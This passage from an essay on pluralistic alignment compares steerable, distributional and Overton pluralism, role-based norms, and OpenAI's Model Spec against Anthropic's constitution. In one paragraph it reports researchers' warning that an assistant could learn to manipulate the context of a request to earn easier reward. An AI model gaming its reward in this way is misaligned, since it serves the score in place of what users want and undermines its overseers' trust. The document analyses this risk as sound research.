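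*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can adopt a stated perspective and reflect it faithfully in its answers. If a purpose, such as "teach nurses", counts as a perspective, this covers both system prompts and conditional rewards. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models trained for particular users among the methods for achieving steerable pluralism.

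*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. Its metaphors for time would involve rivers as often as people's do, so they would be as varied as people's and include the same clichés. If a fifth of the population thought that Argentina was the largest Spanish-speaking country, the model would give that answer a fifth of the time. Sorensen and colleagues agree that this kind of randomness isn't always desirable and give customer support as an example.

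Under *Overton pluralism*, a model gives every reasonable answer, either as a set or combined into a single response. This suits a question about treatments for chronic pain better than a factual question, partly because the researchers define "correct" broadly. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it, so a misconception that nearly everyone shared would count as correct.

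Sorensen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training reduces distributional pluralism by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before assistant training to 0.52 after it, and for Llama 2 13B it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance rose in every other comparison except GPT-3's on a personality test, and the researchers could not confirm how the two GPT-3 versions were related. This is good evidence that the training moved these models away from the spread of human opinion, but moving them back towards it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate or more original.

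A narrower spread of answers may also matter less than it seems. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* relays an argument that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers usually include several perspectives. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) allows for this by marking each response as a yes, a no or both. If a base model argues yes fifty times and no fifty times, and an assistant presents both sides a hundred times, the assistant's answers vary less but each of its users learns more. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer this way, whereas an earlier system needed several models and another to summarise their answers.

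Summarizing several possible responses in one answer works for opinions and advice, but not for metaphors. Someone who wants one line for a poem can't use a summary of five, so for creative work the variety has to come from giving different answers to the same request.

Sorensen and colleagues list further problems. Someone has to choose which perspectives a model may adopt, which answers are reasonable and, for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which population it should resemble. Choosing the set of reasonable answers badly produces false balance. One model may also be unable to satisfy all three definitions, since giving every reasonable answer at once can conflict with giving each answer as often as people do.

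*Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models meant to follow a particular organisation's policy when making decisions, adds an objection about measurement. In one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though some followed the organisation's way of deciding much more closely than others. Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt the stated perspective and not just imitate its results, so checking the results is not enough. An assistant might write ten good methotrexate cases because it keeps to the medical facts or because the request resembled familiar textbook cases, and the difference would show only when the nurse asked about a rarer drug.

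### Norms that fit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should be aligned with the norms appropriate to their social roles instead of with preferences. It also argues that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on those norms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters usually judge how good a response is of its kind, for example by rating how well it follows the instructions, and rarely report what they would enjoy as users. The commenter on Conjecture's post had complained that preference training replaces such judgements with one scale of goodness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the raters' judgements are specific to a context, and that the mistake is to expect a reward model trained on them to work in other contexts.

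If the alignment target is a standard, preferences are evidence about that standard. If most raters choose the moving methotrexate story even though it gives the wrong treatment, they are mistaken about what makes a good teaching case, and the developer should correct the data. The developer would have no grounds for calling their choice a mistake if the preference itself were the target.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most may say yes, and a simple majority is enough to decide the matter if the aim is to please users. But if the aim is to do what is right overall, copyright holders also have a claim, which surveying more users would not capture. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

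A general assistant's role is to be a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what someone wants or carry their preferences from one context into another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person choose without pretending that one is best. It also respects people outside the conversation. If a user asks for the story of how coffee was discovered, such an assistant would favour asking whether they want the history or a tale.

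The researchers accept context-sensitive reward models as an intermediate step, with the context set by a mode or a system prompt. They think this may be adequate for systems of limited scope, but describe it as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. They also warn that a system could gain by manipulating the context. For example, if high scores were easier to earn under the inventive standard, an assistant might learn to turn a student's question into an invitation to play a game. An agent that works with someone for weeks has much more opportunity to do this than an assistant that answers one message at a time.

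The stitching seems less of a defect for factual and creative work than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. They are mainly concerned with assistants that help one person throughout life, as that person's values change and conflict. A user who asks for a metaphor and then for a fact has two purposes that don't deeply conflict. Cases like the methotrexate request are harder because both standards apply within a paragraph.

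The most practical objection to role-based norms is that they are vague. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive account of a good assistant and that society will have to decide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against relying on broad goals, because even a highly intelligent model can't work out from "be helpful and safe" which trade-offs people want it to make. By the same reasoning, "be a good assistant" doesn't settle whether an assistant should plant a dosing error in a teaching case.

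### Whether alignment should apply everywhere

West and Potts propose that alignment techniques "should not be universally applied", because base models beat trained assistants in their experiments on tasks that reward unpredictability. Among the models they tested, those that scored better on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse on these tasks, so a developer who follows the leaderboard could weaken a model's abilities in this area without noticing.

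West and Potts advocate only safe systems for the general public and don't recommend releasing large, untested base models. They leave open whether the trade-off is inherent. They also suggest that being bad at games of bluff could make a model safer, since the skills these games require are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

In these experiments, "alignment" means current training recipes, not the aim of making a model do what people want. If readers value originality in a poem, a model that writes original poems is better aligned with them. The experiments therefore give a good reason to change what creative training rewards, and a weaker reason to drop that training.

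*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* gives a reason to be cautious about skipping the usual training, which promotes safety and factual accuracy together. A developer who skipped it to gain variety could lose both. A base model might invent twenty very different methotrexate patients, but nothing would make it keep their treatment correct. The later paper co-written by West also found that prompting alone makes base models converge, so skipping the training would recover less variety than the poetry contest suggests.

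### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Two developers have published standards that cover both factual and creative work. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, whose order of authority is root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The last two matter most for factual and creative work. Context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level default and "Be creative" as a guideline.

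OpenAI said in March 2026 that truthfulness and objectivity are meant to anchor trust. If a user wants the model to take a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. Treating the two qualities differently makes sense if, as in the earlier calculation, an invented fact does more harm than a dull story. OpenAI's list of the main changes in the August 2026 update covers teenagers, false premises in users' questions and how the model describes its own limits, but not these levels.

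OpenAI is stricter about its own products than about other companies'. In the December 2025 version, it commits to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT override anything above a guideline, so a playful personality can change ChatGPT's tone but not how truthful it must be. OpenAI encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution treats honesty as close to an absolute rule and prohibits even white lies. It leaves room for fiction by applying the rule only to sincere assertions. Claude should also weigh the value of creative work against possible harm, for instance when a novelist wants to write a realistic crime. Operators can give Claude another name and personality or restrict it to certain tasks. But they can't have it give users false information that could deceive them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely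 asks.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Creative work | A guideline that context can change | A value to weigh against possible harm |
| Truthfulness | A default that only an explicit instruction can change | Nearly absolute for sincere claims, while fiction and role-play fall outside it |
| Operator settings | Developers can override many defaults, including user-level ones | Operators can set the persona and the tasks, but can't turn Claude against users |
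| Fixed in every context | Root rules, mostly against catastrophic harm, physical harm, lawbreaking and undermining the order of authority | Hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties |

Neither document makes truthfulness one of its absolute rules, and both would allow the nurse's planted error, the Model Spec because she has given an explicit instruction and the constitution because she and Claude both know that the sentence isn't a sincere claim.

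The documents diverge when an operator wants the assistant to tell users something false without their knowing it. Suppose a company that runs a medical mystery game tells the assistant to insist that the patient is real, even if a player sincerely asks. Under the Model Spec, this instruction would override a default, and OpenAI could object only on the basis of a root rule or its usage policies. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to follow it.

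A default against saying anything untrue could also affect fiction that it formally permits. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter, discussing how to word such a default, accepted that a request for a story would clearly fall under the proposed exception but still expected the default to hold the model back. The experiment with Alice and Bob shows that this kind of spillover is possible, but no experiment described here measures it for a truthfulness default. A developer could measure it by comparing stories from models trained with and without the default.

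### Who decides the contexts

One objection to a context rule is that it only moves the problem, because someone still has to decide what the contexts are, which standard applies to each and which context a request belongs to. For example, a developer who classes obituaries as creative writing has made a choice about how accurate they need to be, and bereaved families might dispute it. Sorensen and colleagues concede that choosing perspectives raises the same problem, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede it about choosing norms.

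The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a single overall preference. Someone chose the raters, wrote their instructions and decided which prompts they would see. In the earlier coffee example, the mix of raters, the voting rule implicit in the training loss and the value of β meant that parents would almost never get a bedtime story, although nobody chose that outcome.

The best argument for a context rule is that people can read it and dispute it. If a developer writes that the assistant should treat a request as factual whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the user wants facts, novelists can object to the figure. OpenAI similarly argues that its Model Spec lets people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a bug or a deliberate choice. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. It aims to make the rules clear enough that one person can write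 an answer that another would recognise as clearly inside or outside them.

Anthropic's constitution is also public, but it generally favours judgement over strict rules. That should help with cases nobody foresaw, such as the planted error. But critics can test less in advance, because two careful readers could expect different answers from the same text.

Being able to dispute a rule in the Model Spec does not give someone a say in it, because OpenAI staff have final approval of changes. The company acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document, partly because training lags behind it and partly because models can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. Evaluations such as Guo and Wolfe's can reveal some of these gaps, but *Whose Alignment?* gives a reason not to rely on outputs alone.

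An average doesn't have to stay hidden, either. Sorensen and colleagues describe benchmarks that model each member of a "jury" separately and then combine their scores with a stated formula:

w = [(1/n) · Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of jurors, jᵢ is juror i's score, and α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied jurors. When α = 0, w is the ordinary average. When α = 1, it is the geometric mean, and as α grows, it approaches the lowest score.

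Suppose the nurse and a novelist score two methotrexate cases. The nurse gives a vivid case with the wrong treatment 1 and the novelist gives it 10, while both give a plain, accurate case 5. The vivid case wins by 5.5 to 5 on the ordinary average, but loses by about 3.2 to 5 at α = 1 and by 1 to 5 on the lowest score. If the developer publishes the jury and α, people can dispute them as easily as a context rule. But the formula would still choose one case for both people, whereas a context rule could give the nurse the accurate case and the novelist the vivid one.
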